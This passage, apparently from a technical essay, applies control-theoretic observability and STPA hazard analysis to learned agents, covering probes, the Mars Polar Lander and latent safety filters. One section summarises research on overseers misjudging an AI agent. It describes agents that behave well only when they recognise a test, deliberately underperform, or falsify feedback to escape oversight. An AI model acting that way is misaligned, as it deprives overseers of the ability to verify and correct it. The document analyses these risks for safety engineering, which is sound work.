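Transformers have much of the same freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, rotates the activations that pass between a transformer's blocks. The weights that write to those activations apply the rotation and the weights that read from them undo it, so the model's output doesn't change. This works with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step in each block, because RMSNorm divides the activations by their overall length, which a rotation doesn't change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that LayerNorm, an older version, doesn't allow every rotation, because it also subtracts the activations' average. *Independence Tests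 for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated language model gives the same outputs as the original for every input, and notes that such a change can generally go undetected.

The choice of coordinates is even freer inside the attention layers. One weight matrix produces the "value" vectors and another is applied to them. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of coordinates between the two leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the output can determine at most the product of the two matrices.

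A probe trained on the original model would fail on its rotated copy, even though no user could tell the two models apart by their text. If the probe has weights p and the activations are g, its reading is $p^{\mathsf T}g$. In the copy the activations are Qg, so the probe would need weights Qp to give the same reading.

Many recurrent networks have far less freedom. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

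$$x(t+1) = Dx(t) + \sigma(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t)$$

where D is diagonal and σ is a function such as tanh that acts on each number separately. Mixing the numbers before σ isn't the same as mixing them afterwards. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.96, while tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. The only coordinate changes that pass through σ unaltered are those that reorder the units or flip their signs, and there are just eight of these for a network with two units. Albertini and Sontag proved that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, two such networks behave identically only if one of these changes turns one into the other.

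Their follow-up, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, extends a version of the result without the D term to any starting state and shows that this extension requires observability. Without observability, the same network can behave identically from two starting states even though no reordering turns one state into the other.

So behaviour can sometimes determine a network's internal numbers. The theorem covers simpler networks than the warehouse robot's, and it assumes that the outputs match exactly on every possible input, which no finite test can establish. Even where the theorem applies, an overseer could work out all the weights into and out of unit 7, up to sign, without learning that unit 7 responds to people.

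### A case of each combination

| | State can be reconstructed | State can't be reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning known** | A train tracked by a position sensor | The same train when the sensor has an unknown constant error |
| **Meaning unknown** | A small network with every activation on record | A closed chatbot with a hidden system prompt |

The state in a textbook state estimator can be both reconstructed and understood. If a train's consecutive position readings are 10 and 14, its speed is 4 per step. The engineer knows that the two numbers in the state are position and speed because she chose those variables from mechanics before she wrote any equations. With a learned agent, training determines the numbers first, and people try to interpret them afterwards.

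Now suppose the position sensor has a constant error of unknown size, and the engineer adds this error to the state. The observability matrix for the state (speed, position, error) has rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), and its rank is only 2. If two trains have the same speed, one at position 10 with no error and the other at position 7 with an error of 3, they give the same readings forever. The engineer understands every term in her filter, but she needs another instrument, such as a marker beside the track, to find the error.

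Kalman's example is an electrical circuit. Its state consists of the magnetic flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor, its input is a voltage, and its output is the current flowing in. When the components match in a particular way, the current depends on the difference between flux and charge but not on their sum. If the two start out equal, they remain equal, and from outside the circuit looks like a plain resistor, however much energy it is storing. Kalman exposed the hidden part by replacing flux and charge with two new coordinates, half their sum and half their difference. An observer can reconstruct only the second, and neither has a physical name as flux and charge do.

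The warehouse robot could have the same problem as the circuit. If its log leaves out the random draws, the engineer might know what every possible value of $z_t$ represents but not which value the robot had when the collision happened.

For a state that is fully recorded but not understood, the 21 Sokoban channels that nobody could label are one example. A more worrying one comes from networks so small that they ought to hold no secrets. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, so a complete record of its activations would fit on a page. The researchers then searched for explanations that pass the field's own tests and found too many:

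- Several different circuits, or parts of the network, reproduced its behaviour with no errors.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Both of the candidate algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly under intervention.
- Each algorithm matched in more than one place.

This matters to an investigator because competing algorithms can imply different things about what the network represented at a given moment. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1, then rules out the case where both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's intermediate value "at least one" is true, while the second's "first but not second" is false. If explanations of both kinds pass every test, there is no single answer to what the network "believed", even with a perfect record.

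Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the network. That seems right for steering a network but less satisfactory for explaining why it failed. It also isn't clear how far their result extends, because they chose tiny networks so they could check every candidate explanation, and a network that does more may have fewer rival explanations. The usual complaint about explanations of large models is that they cover too little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token rather than behaviour that unfolds over many.

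Whether a state is observable depends on the system and its sensors, and two competent people with the same equations will agree about it. By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the best explanation of a network depends partly on which concepts the interpreter already has. If so, one team could understand a state while another team with exactly the same record does not.

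Users of a closed chatbot can neither reconstruct its latent state nor understand it. They can't see the system prompt, and the GPT-2 experiments with hidden tokens showed that many different hidden contents can produce the same text. They also can't study how the model uses its instructions, because probes and interventions require access to the activations. Outsiders usually face both problems at once, which may be one reason people confuse them.

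### A probe as an extra sensor

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the distinction fades in practice. Once researchers have validated a probe, it works like a new sensor. In the version of the landing controller that outputs only its altitude belief, C is (1, 0), the rank is 1, and the contact belief is hidden. If the developer trains a probe for the contact belief and sends its readings to the evaluator, C gains a row:

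$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rank rises to 2, so interpretability research has made an unobservable state observable. This could be useful, since a developer might agree to share one reading without handing over the weights.

But almost any other row would have raised the rank too. Suppose the extra sensor reads five times the altitude belief plus the contact belief, which nobody would call a concept. In the state (2, 1), the evaluator receives 2 and 11, subtracts 5 × 2 from 11, and gets a contact belief of 1. Two weights picked at random would almost certainly work too. Validating the probe established that the recovered number is a belief about contact, but it contributed nothing to the rank.

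The developer's engineer, by contrast, already records every activation, so the probe's row is a weighted sum of rows she has and makes the state no more observable to her. The probe does identify a combination of activations worth looking at, which is specified by F in the notation of functional observability. Given F, she can use control theory to determine whether someone with less access could recover Fx, but she can't use it to find F.

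A probe can go wrong in two ways, and the evaluator can detect only one of them from his equations. Suppose he thinks the probe reads only the contact belief, but it reads the contact belief plus 0.3 times the altitude belief. From the state (2, 1), the first reading is 1.6. He expects the next reading to be half that, 0.8, but it is 1.04. If he knows the dynamics, the mismatch shows him that he was wrong about what the probe reads.

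The other error is to name $x_2$ incorrectly. Suppose the engineer calls it a belief about contact, but it really tracks how slowly the craft is descending. If the craft moved slowest at touchdown in every test landing, the readings would still fit the equations perfectly. Interventions could also seem to confirm the name, since a belief about contact should make the controller cut the engine, and raising $x_2$ may do exactly that. But such interventions don't test what makes $x_2$ rise in the first place. To test that, the engineer would have to bring the craft almost to a halt above the ground and see whether the reading rises.

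A label that was once correct can also become wrong. Suppose the developer retrains the controller, and the new version stores w instead of x. Its outputs are identical, so no test of behaviour would detect the change, and the rank is still 2 at every step. The old probe still reads the second stored number. At step 0 the probe reads 1 and the contact belief is 1, so a spot check there would pass. Over the next two steps the belief falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, while the probe reads 1.3 and then 1.37.

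Retraining is unlikely to produce such a neat switch. A short round of further training starts from the old weights and probably leaves most directions roughly where they were, though this needs checking for each model. Training from scratch is riskier. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) examines how networks trained on the same task, with similar scores, can arrive at quite different internal solutions. It also finds that some factors, such as task complexity, make the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, or the reverse. An engineer therefore can't rely on comparing weights to decide whether an old probe still applies.

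A probe can fail under new conditions even if the network stays the same, as the truth probes did on negated sentences. Ordinary instruments drift too, but the maker of a pressure gauge knows what makes the needle move and can say which conditions will make it misread. An engineer has comparable knowledge of a probe only if she has traced the circuit that writes the variable. Otherwise she has to retest the probe against an independent record of the world whenever the network or its surroundings change.

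## What does STPA ask about a controller's process model?

The engineer investigating the warehouse collision suspects that the robot acted on a false belief. Before an accident happens, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify beliefs that could cause one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based STPA on her accident model, STAMP, in which accidents result from inadequate control over a system, whether or not any component has failed. CAST, a companion method for analyzing accidents that have already happened, is also based on STAMP.

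### The four steps

The handbook of Leveson and Thomas (2018) explains the four steps using an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes, the autobrake.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst-case environment, such as too little deceleration after landing.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it can send and the feedback it receives.
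3. They go through the commands and identify unsafe control actions, which are contexts in which giving a command, or failing to give it, leads to a hazard.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe control action, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The aircraft examples below are from the handbook, and the robot examples are made up to match.

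| What makes the command unsafe | Autobrake | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Doesn't brake while the aircraft rolls after landing | Doesn't brake with a worker in its path |
| The controller gives it in the wrong context | Brakes during a normal take-off | Drives off while a worker is loading it |
| The timing or order is wrong | Brakes too long after touchdown | Brakes too long after a worker steps out |
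| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Releases the brakes before the aircraft slows to taxi speed | Releases the brakes before the worker has left the aisle |

The context has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it. "Brakes during a normal take-off" is acceptable, but "brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because a wrong belief is only one of several possible causes of the braking. At the second step, analysts ask what a controller needs to know, such as whether the aircraft has landed, to work out what feedback it needs. They don't look for ways its beliefs could be wrong until the fourth step. An analyst could complete the first three steps for the warehouse robot without looking inside it.

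Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison so far, it found all the causes that older methods such as fault trees found, and many more. Their handbook leaves out references on purpose, so readers can't check this claim from the handbook alone.

### What a controller believes

In STPA's control loop, a controller sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which holds its beliefs, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to choose commands. The controller can also be a person, whose process model engineers usually call a mental model.

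In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) lists three things that every process model must contain: the current state of the process, the ways in which that state can change, and the required relations among its variables. A thermostat's model needs only the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a rule about how heating changes the room. The required relation is that the two temperatures should match. A model for controlling air traffic needs far more variables.

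Some of a controller's beliefs are implicit in its settings rather than stored as statements about the world. For example, Leveson and Thomas count the tuning constants of a standard industrial regulator as beliefs about how the process responds. If the constants are wrong for the process, the regulator can become unstable even though its sensor readings are correct.

### How a process model becomes wrong

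Accidents often happen because a process model doesn't match the process. Leveson and the handbook trace many of these mismatches to feedback, which can go wrong in several ways:

- **Missing:** Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia, its cockpit displays left out the waypoints behind the aircraft. This made it harder for the crew to realise that they had already passed the one they were looking for.
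- **False:** In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, an indicator reported the electrical signal to a valve, not the valve's actual position.
- **Late:** If a filter delays the wheel-speed signal, the autobrake may still represent the aircraft as airborne after it has touched down.
- **Misread:** The attitude control software of the Ariane 501 rocket treated an error message as data and sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

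A process model can also be wrong from the start. A typing error on a data tape gave the attitude control software of a Titan/Centaur rocket a faulty process model, and the rocket and its satellite were lost. Each group involved in testing assumed another group was testing the software with the actual tape.

To find such flaws in advance, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe control action, such as the autobrake failing to brake after landing. The autobrake's process model might wrongly indicate that the aircraft has already stopped. The analyst then looks for feedback that could cause this error, and finds that the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The process model might also wrongly indicate that the aircraft is still in the air, which could happen if the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly.

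The analyst proposes the belief and then checks whether the design allows it, without ever reading it from a machine. She can check this because its designers specified how the autobrake interprets wheel speeds.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is an example of a false belief with fatal results for a machine. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, his teaching slides, traces the accident around the control loop:

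1. The landing legs deployed during the descent, as planned, and vibrated within their design limits.
2. The vibration caused the footpad sensors to send a momentary touchdown signal to the computer.
3. The computer's process model now represented the spacecraft as being on the ground.
4. The control algorithm was to shut down the engines after landing, so the computer shut them down.
5. The lander was still in the air. It fell and crashed.

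Thomas stresses that every component did what its designers intended. The control algorithm chose the right command for a craft that had landed, but the craft hadn't landed. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software requirements didn't mention the false signals, even though engineers expected the legs to produce them. They suggest the signals may have been left out because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread out the processor's work.

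The legs deployed about 4.8 kilometres up, but the engines shut down at about 130 feet (40 metres), according to Spaceflight Now's report on an independent assessment team's findings. The software must therefore have stored the false indication for most of the descent before acting on it, much as a learned agent can store information in memory and act on it later.

Unlike a learned agent's latent state, the lander's belief was a named variable in software that people had written. An engineer can search such code for every line that sets or uses the variable, so she can find out what changes the belief and what it affects without training a probe. She can also check whether the name is accurate. A variable named for touchdown might record only that a leg sensor had fired at some point.

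The code made clear what the variable meant, but its value during the actual flight could only be inferred, because the lander sent no data during its descent. A review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, found "compelling evidence" that the engines had shut down early, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Without flight data, the board couldn't confirm this or rule out other causes, such as a landing site that the craft could not have survived.

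Testing had missed the problem too. During a test of the whole lander, the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals didn't show up, and engineers never repeated the test with the correct wiring. A program that ignored false signals and one that accepted them would both have passed that test.

### Four conditions for control

Leveson gives four conditions that a controller must meet in order to control a process:

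- **Goal:** it must have one or more goals, such as holding a temperature.
- **Action:** it must be able to affect the state of the system.
- **Model:** it must "be (or contain)" a model of the system.
- **Observability:** it must be able to ascertain the state of the system.

Thomas credits the list to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In a 2014 article on safety management, Björn Wahlström and Carl Rollenhagen gave a similar list: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function, which corresponds to the goal.

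Thomas words the model condition slightly differently, saying that a controller must "have (or contain)" a model. The difference matters for learned agents because an engineer could in principle find and examine a model that the controller contains, as researchers found the plan inside the Sokoban agents. If the controller itself is the model, there may be no separate part to find, because its beliefs about the process are spread through whatever turns its inputs into commands.

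Observability and the model are separate conditions because a controller can meet one without the other. In Leveson's control loop, observability belongs to the feedback channel and the model to the controller. The earlier reconstruction examples show both failures. The overseer had all the outputs he needed, but his model was wrong because he thought the contact belief faded at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The engineer had the right model but couldn't determine the train's position because its position sensor had an unknown constant error.

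The observability condition in this list requires that the controller be able to determine the state of the controlled process. The lander's computer, for example, had to be able to detect whether the craft was on the ground. None of the four conditions requires that anyone else be able to determine what the computer's process model contained, so a controller could satisfy them all and still have a latent state that no outsider could reconstruct or understand.

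### The two places of a learned agent

A component can be a controller in one loop and the controlled process in another. Leveson and Thomas give the example of aircraft automation, which controls the aircraft's physical systems while the flight crew controls the automation. A learned agent can also have both roles, and each involves a different process model.

| | Robot as controller | Robot as controlled process |
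|---|---|---|
| Controller | The robot's network | Its human supervisors |
| Controlled process | The robot's motors and the aisle around it | The robot, including its network |
| Commands | Drive, turn, brake | Start, stop, restrict, retrain |
| Feedback | Camera images | Logs of the robot's commands, footage from a ceiling camera, perhaps stored activations |
| Process model | What the robot's network represents about the aisle | What the supervisors believe about the robot |
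| Observability condition | The robot can tell whether the aisle is clear | The supervisors can tell what state the robot is in |

When the robot is the controller, its latent state x holds the part of the process model that changes from moment to moment, such as whether someone is in the aisle. The network's weights, especially those of the recurrent model, encode how the aisle can change. These weights are similar to the regulator's tuning constants, except that nobody chose them individually. The required relations, such as keeping clear of people, may not be explicitly represented anywhere. Training may only have produced a policy that usually respects them.

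When the robot is the controlled process, the relevant process model is in its supervisors' heads and documents. An analyst can ask the supervisors what they believe. Leveson's observability condition comes closest to the observability of an agent's latent state in this loop, because the supervisors are trying to infer the robot's state from its outputs. They may not need the whole state. Thomas writes on one slide that a controller must be able to ascertain the "relevant" states, which resembles functional observability.

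An accident can involve errors in both the robot's process model and its supervisors'. Suppose the robot can't detect a worker in dim light, so its latent state represents the aisle as clear. The supervisors believe it can detect workers in dim light, so they let it run at dusk. The robot's unsafe control action is failing to brake, and the supervisors' is failing to stop it from operating at dusk. Giving the supervisors an accurate model of the robot could prevent the accident even if the robot's own model stayed wrong.

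### When overseers are wrong about an agent

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, study the loop in which humans are the controllers and an AI system is part of the controlled process. They leave out AI controllers, so their analysis doesn't cover the warehouse robot's own model of the aisle. (The adaptations of STPA to learned controllers are a separate line of work.)

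They describe six ways the human controller's process model can be wrong. The last column of the table is an addition to their list and covers whether more testing would reveal each error.

| What the overseers believe | What is true | Could more testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues the intended goal X | The reward used in training specified a different goal, X′ | Yes, with a test in which X and X′ lead to different actions |
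| The agent pursues X | Training produced an agent with some other goal, Y | Yes, with a test in which X and Y lead to different actions |
| Tests have verified the agent's goals | The agent recognises tests and behaves well until it is unlikely to be caught | Only if the agent doesn't recognise the test |
| The agent has limited abilities | It is more capable than they think | Yes, unless it deliberately underperforms |
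| The agent can do the job | It is too weak for the job | Yes, with realistic tests |
| Conditions still resemble those in training | Conditions have changed and the agent copes badly | Only if someone anticipates the change or notices it |

The case of X and X′ can be described in terms of indistinguishable states. Suppose X is to make deliveries without hitting anyone, while X′ is to make them without hitting anyone in a high-visibility vest. If everyone in the tests wears a vest, a robot behaves identically with either goal, however many tests are run. But a robot with goal X′ might hit a visitor who isn't wearing a vest.

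A goal like this would be encoded mainly in the weights, but it can be treated as a part of the state that never changes, as the engineer did with her position sensor's constant error. Let y(u; g) be the record of outputs that a robot with goal g produces under a sequence of inputs u, starting from the same state in every other respect. Let T be the set of input sequences in the tests. (Any random draws are also the same in both cases.) Then

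$$y(u; X) = y(u; X') \quad \text{for every } u \in T$$

$$y(u^*; X) \neq y(u^*; X') \quad \text{for some } u^* \notin T$$

The first line describes two states, X and X′, that the tests cannot distinguish. In the second, the visitor provides an input sequence u* that separates them, so they are indistinguishable only under the test inputs. Similarly, the nonlinear controller's stored number had no effect on its output until someone set the input to 1.

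If the goals were indistinguishable under every input and the overseers recorded everything the robot did, the difference between X and X′ could never affect anyone, because the robot would always behave the same way. A hidden difference in goals can cause harm only if it changes what the robot does in a situation nobody tested, or changes behaviour nobody recorded. Barrett and colleagues describe the first case, in which an agent fails under conditions the tests didn't cover.

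So the variety of the overseers' tests matters more than the number. They would learn nothing about which goal the robot has from ten thousand more deliveries past people in vests, but they could learn which of these two goals it has from one delivery past a dummy without a vest. To choose that test, someone first has to think of X′.

Deception is harder to test for because the agent's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. If it acts as though its goal were X whenever it recognises one, no number of recognisable tests will reveal its real goal. The overseers need a test that the agent mistakes for ordinary operation and in which its real goal would make it act differently. The agent may also wait for an opportunity that no test offers.

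Barrett and colleagues point out that an agent could also manipulate the feedback that reaches its controller, if it understands its situation and wants to avoid oversight. The STPA handbook already includes a question for security analysts about how an adversary could falsify feedback, and in this case the adversary would be the controlled process.

The agent may also not carry out a command from the human controller. Barrett and colleagues list four reasons. The agent may pursue only some of the intended goals, rank them differently, or have goals of its own. It may also understand the intended goals better than its controller does and refuse a command that would create a hazard. Overseers could mistake this last kind of refusal for disobedience and force the dangerous command through.

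These scenarios come from reasoning about a simple control loop, not from a collection of accidents, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim they are exhaustive. They tried their framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. They also compare the agent's flags with threat information from other sources, which could reveal a missed threat that the samples didn't include.

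Barrett and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability better suited to developing an agent than to operating it, and they expect feedback during operation to come mainly from behaviour. But a validated probe can also run while the agent is working, as an additional sensor for its overseers. In the robot's case, a probe for "person in the aisle" might respond to workers in vests but not to the visitor. That would reveal a gap in the robot's perception, but not whether its goal was X or X′, because a robot could detect the visitor and still have no goal of avoiding her.

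## Does process-model analysis need observability, interpretability or something less?

The Mars Polar Lander's software had a named variable for touchdown, so engineers could look up what set it and what it affected. Suppose a successor replaces this software with a trained network. The network receives radar altitude, descent speed and footpad signals, carries a latent state x of several hundred numbers from step to step, and outputs thrust commands, including engine shutdown. None of the numbers in x has a label. How much a safety engineer needs to know about x depends on what she is trying to do.

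| What the engineer wants to do | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Suppose that the lander wrongly registers touchdown | No access to x |
| Explain why it wrongly registered touchdown | The location of the touchdown belief in x, and evidence that this belief drives the engine command |
| Check the touchdown belief during a descent | Functional observability of that belief, and a reading of it with known error rates |
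| Claim that the lander has no other dangerous false belief | A complete account of everything in x that affects its commands |

### Supposing that a belief is wrong

The engineer can list the important variables from the physics of landing: altitude, speed, tilt, remaining fuel and whether the legs have touched the ground. She then works out what would happen if the lander got one of them wrong. If it registers touchdown at 40 metres, it will shut down its engines and fall, so she requires that the engines never shut down above, say, 2 metres. She doesn't need x for any of this, because her list contains what a safe controller would have to track, whatever this one has learned.

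The network may not use her variables, however. It might have learned to shut down after a certain pattern of vibration and low thrust, without representing contact with the ground. Her "false belief about touchdown" would then describe nothing in the network. Her requirement would still be right, since a shutdown at 40 metres is fatal whatever causes it. But she could miss a scenario that makes sense only in terms of the network's own variables, such as a shutdown just after the lander throttles back to avoid a boulder.

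She also loses a quick way to check whether a scenario is possible. In the original software she could look up what sets the touchdown belief, but with the learned agent she has to simulate leg vibration and see whether the engines shut down.

### Testing behaviour instead of modelling beliefs

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) base their hazard analysis on tests of this kind. They argue that ordinary STPA doesn't suit an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because analysts can't isolate the part of the network that produces a particular command. So instead of modelling the agent, they divide its mission into phases, test it in each phase under increasingly difficult conditions, and look for conditions associated with failure.

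Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has a laser range-finder, GPS and motion sensors. The analysts defined three hazards: the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. After 50 trials to tune the training settings, they trained the drone on the whole mission for 20 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

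The framework specifies a wide range of disturbances:

- **Sensors:** random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, a blockage of up to half the field of view, and a delay of up to five frames
- **Motors:** a lag of up to five time steps, and noise of up to 0.5
- **Surroundings:** wind of up to 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second), fog of any density, and moving obstacles

The published results cover only obstacle avoidance, and within that only the effects of wind and tree arrangement. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

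| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures near the three trees to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak, and those in medium wind to manoeuvres that were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those it was trained on.

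The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. Even in calm air, where the drone succeeded every time, it came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is one of the three hazards the analysis was meant to prevent. The sample is also small. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

The tests found that performance collapses somewhere between wind speeds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second, and an operator can act on this without knowing anything about the network. They don't show what the drone got wrong. It has no wind sensor, so it may have misjudged the wind. It may also have misjudged its distance from the tree, or represented both correctly and responded badly. A wind sensor could help with the first problem but probably not with the others. Senczyszyn and colleagues chose to train the drone further, with 3 million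 steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results to future work.

RL-STPA replaces the process model with a map of the conditions under which the agent fails. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this map shows statistical correlations rather than causes and may miss rare failures. Their framework also allows analysts to use the network's internals, by dividing the agent's behaviour according to similar activation patterns and by using interpretability techniques to find critical decisions. The drone study, however, divides the mission only by phase.

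### Explaining why a belief went wrong

Suppose the engineer finds that simulated leg vibration makes the lander shut down its engines early. She could treat this as an explanation and filter the vibration out of the footpad signals. If the filter works, why should she look inside the network?

She can learn a lot without doing so. If the legs vibrate high above the surface but the engines shut down minutes later, x must have stored some trace of the vibration. But a filter for leg vibration wouldn't protect the lander from other events that leave the same trace, such as a jolt when the parachute detaches. She could test the jolt too, but only if she thought of it. If she knew where x stores the trace, she could follow the connections that write to it and get a list of possible triggers. She would also have to reset the trace just before the shutdown and check that the engines keep burning,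 because she might have found a number that changes with vibration but has no effect on the engines.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, made an early attempt to extend STPA into the network. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All 31 treated the learned component as a single box, and only two modelled its development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development to the control structure and divides the network into its layers.

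They tried it on an automatic emergency brake for cars. The brake is controlled by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA identifies the unsafe control action "does not provide the correct action signal". DeepSTPA adds several possible sources of this failure:

- The developer designs an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal.
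- The developer chooses unsuitable training settings.
- An image-processing layer moves its small grid of weights across the image in steps that are too large, so that it extracts too little information.
- The network's estimate of the best available reward differs from the true value.

They list causes of the wrong reward estimate, such as poor generalisation and rewards that are too rare during training. Their remedies include more varied training data and extra intermediate rewards.

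These are sensible things for a developer to check. For example, an image-processing layer that is too coarse could explain why information about an obstacle never reached the network's later layers. But DeepSTPA covers the network's design, not what its numbers came to represent in training. An engineer could write the same list for almost any deep Q-network before it was trained, so the list can't explain why one particular car failed to brake. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial" in identifying hazards and their causes, but these ratings are their own judgement, not the result of a test on known failures. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult than ordinary STPA.

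The Sokoban studies come much closer to what the lander's engineer needs, because the researchers located a plan inside the agent, changed it and saw the agent's moves change. None of the work described here includes such an experiment in an STPA analysis.

### Checking a belief during operation

To check the touchdown belief during a descent, a monitor needs only one function of x, b(x). A monitor on board can read x directly, but engineers on Earth have only the telemetry, so they need b(x) to be functionally observable from it. They could ensure this by having the lander transmit b(x).

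Robotics researchers already read single quantities from large latent states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot with a latent state of 544 numbers and a classifier that uses them to determine whether a failure, such as a spill, has occurred. A latent safety filter uses readings like this to replace actions that would lead to failure.

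But such a filter infers the condition of the world from the agent's own state, which is a poor way to catch a false belief. If x is the same in the air and on the ground, a classifier that reads only x must give the same answer in both cases. A monitor might notice that the lander has registered touchdown at 40 metres if x still represents the altitude correctly, but if the altitude is wrong too, the monitor will make the same mistake as the lander.

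In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a safety filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one Dreamer world model on ordinary colour images and another on colour and infrared images. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time. The filter with colour images alone failed in 85 per cent of trials, because colour reveals little about temperature until the wax visibly melts.

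An evaluation that reported only raw accuracy could have missed the problem. A linear probe on the colour images' encoding classified moments as safe or unsafe with 87 per cent accuracy, but most moments were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, accuracy fell to 63 per cent; guessing would score 50. They estimated that the colour images removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 per cent for infrared.

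This is why the engineer needs the error rates of her reading, and in particular how often it misses a dangerous case. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use a statistical method called conformal calibration to limit the miss rate. Suppose a monitor gives every proposed engine shutdown a danger score and refuses it if the score is at least τ. The engineer collects n dangerous shutdowns that nobody used in training, with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$. To limit the miss rate to δ, she sets

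$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor, \qquad \tau = \text{the } k\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \ldots, s_n$$

If a new dangerous shutdown comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the k-th smallest of the old ones is therefore at most k/(n + 1), so

$$P(s_{n+1} < \tau) \le \delta$$

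She needs at least 19 dangerous examples for a miss rate of 5 per cent, and at least 999 for 0.1 per cent. A simulator can supply them, but if none of its dangerous shutdowns involves leg vibration, the guarantee doesn't cover the case that probably destroyed the original lander. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate.

A monitor can achieve a low miss rate by refusing nearly every action. Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this refusal the latent state makes unavoidable. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. For example, if 30 of 200 safe shutdowns share a cell with a dangerous shutdown, the overlap is 15 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous shutdown in the data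 must refuse at least those 30.

One study compared three designs on a simulated navigation task. The first put a classifier on the planner's latent state, the second also trained that latent state to predict safety, and the third gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discarded, but not information missing from the sensor data.

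If the lander's radar altimeter is reliable, the engineer should install a simple interlock that blocks any engine shutdown above 2 metres. The interlock would not need to read x. A monitor that does read x would need an independent altitude reading anyway, to tell a false belief from a true one.

Reading the belief gives earlier warning than the interlock does. The Mars Polar Lander probably stored its false touchdown signal for most of the descent, and a monitor could have used that time to reset it. The interlock would have acted only when the lander tried to shut down its engines. Early warning matters more when an agent's bad decisions are hard to block at the last moment, as when a car has already entered a bend too fast.

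### Can an agent flag its own mistakes?

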